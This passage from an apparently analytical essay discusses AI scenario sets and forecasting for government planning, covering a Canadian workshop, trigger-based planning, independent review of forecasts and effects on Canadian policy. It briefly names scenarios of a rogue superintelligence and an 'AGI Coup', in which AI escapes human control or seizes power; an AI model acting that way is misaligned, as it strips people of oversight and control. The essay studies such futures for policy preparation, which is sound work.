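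Most sets also come without probabilities, but readers can infer them from the number of scenarios. Superintelligence arrives by 2030 in three of the five Canadian scenarios, so a reader who weights all five equally gives it a 60 per cent chance. Tetlock's experts made a similar mistake about the ways Canada might break up. Cass-Beggs and da Mota's argument doesn't depend on so high a probability, because they say even a 5 per cent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would oblige governments to prepare.

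The report's wording implies quite different odds for its five scenarios. In footnotes, Cass-Beggs and da Mota call both a stall and reliable human control of superintelligence "highly unrealistic", which leaves Precarious Precipice and Rogue ASI as the two futures they take most seriously. The summary chart, however, presents all five scenarios alike.

There is little direct evidence on how readers of AI scenarios choose among them. People often suspect that readers choose the middle one, so some designers write an even number of scenarios, and the Centre for Future Generations says that none of its five is business as usual. The Dutch planners, however, used only the high-growth scenarios, and the retellings of the AI sets don't favour the middle either. Network for Strategic Analysis (2026), a Canadian policy forum, reports that the Ottawa exercise "concluded governments must prepare now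 for human-level or superhuman systems within five years". That is close to the main recommendation, but it omits the other scenarios and the word "possibility". A copy of RAND's announcement on geopolitic.ro (2025) describes three of the eight futures, not including The AGI Coup.

A wrong guess does less damage to a set of scenarios than to a single story. In one of the five scenarios by Özcan and colleagues, AI progress stalls and models in 2026 still fail at basic reasoning. That was plainly wrong by the end of 2026, but it didn't discredit the other four scenarios, whereas each date that AI 2027 misses counts against its whole plot. However, if a set covers a wide enough range, its writers can hardly be wrong, so they learn less from what happens.

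### Plans that respond to signs

Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than to optimise a plan around one predicted date. They compare this to defence planning, where officials prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and would have enormous consequences. Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to estimate how a policy would change the odds. A minister can do little with a forecast that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening if she doesn't know whether anything she does would lower that to 10.

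They recommend choosing observable triggers for reassessing plans. For example, officials who expect slow progress should reconsider once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or once it has largely automated more than half of AI research. Sarma and colleagues warn against letting such signs set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and outgrown benchmarks meant to last for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy.

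Choosing a useful trigger still requires a forecast. Suppose a ministry needs a year to prepare a response and wants it ready by the time AI can do a two-week project, or about 80 hours of work. If the length of task AI can do doubles every seven months, the ministry should start preparing when AI can do about 24 hours of work, but if it doubles every four months, the ministry should start at 10 hours.

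A few small teams built the most influential models of AI progress, and outsiders have rarely tried to reproduce them. Sarma and colleagues' other main recommendation is that funders pay for independent replications, rival models and reviewers whose job is to find flaws in forecasts. titotal's critique of AI 2027 was this kind of review, but it happened only because one physicist chose to write it. Sarma and colleagues also say that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

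That advice is slightly at odds with how they wrote the review. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the text, which discusses the progress of all three companies, among others. The human researchers supplied the outlines and direction, checked every citation and revised the drafts many times. They found references to papers that didn't exist, and claims stated more confidently than in their sources. They saw no sign of a consistent bias in the errors, but a false citation is much easier to catch than an argument that every model left out. The recommendations are simple enough for readers to judge without trusting the drafting.

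### Looking for a decision

Canada published a national AI strategy, *AI for All*, in June 2026, more than a year after the Ottawa workshop. Two critics argue that it neglects security. Marijan, in *Canada’s AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy*, says it largely overlooks the international and security side of AI. Eom (2026), in *AI for All, Security for Whom?*, says it uses the vocabulary of security but is built as industrial policy, with billions of dollars for computing power, talent and Canadian companies. CIGI, which published Marijan's piece, co-hosted the workshop. The strategy partly fits the workshop report's advice, because the report's no-regrets list includes investment in skills and computing power, but a government interested only in economic growth could have chosen the same measures.

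The Privy Council Office knew of the idea of a sudden leap in AI before the workshop. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Inventory* (2023) had warned of "moments of strategic surprise" two years earlier. The Network for Strategic Analysis notes that more than thirty Canadian MPs and senators have called superintelligence a national security priority, but doesn't connect this with the workshop.

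It is also unclear whether the British scenarios influenced policy. The government launched its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit, soon after its scientists published the scenarios, but the institute grew out of a taskforce that ministers had set up months before.

The workshop's most visible follow-up inside the Canadian government was another set of scenarios. Staff from Policy Horizons Canada, the government's foresight unit, had led two of the discussion groups in Ottawa. In February 2026 the unit published four scenarios of its own in *Foresight on AI* (2026), which offers them "not as predictions" but as a way to question assumptions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a paper on possible paths for AI up to 2030 in the same month. Policy Horizons may have planned its scenarios regardless of the workshop.

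The workshop may have had effects that remain secret. Many participants worked in security and intelligence, and they met under a rule against revealing who said what. If one of them later rewrote a contingency plan, the public would probably not hear of it for years.
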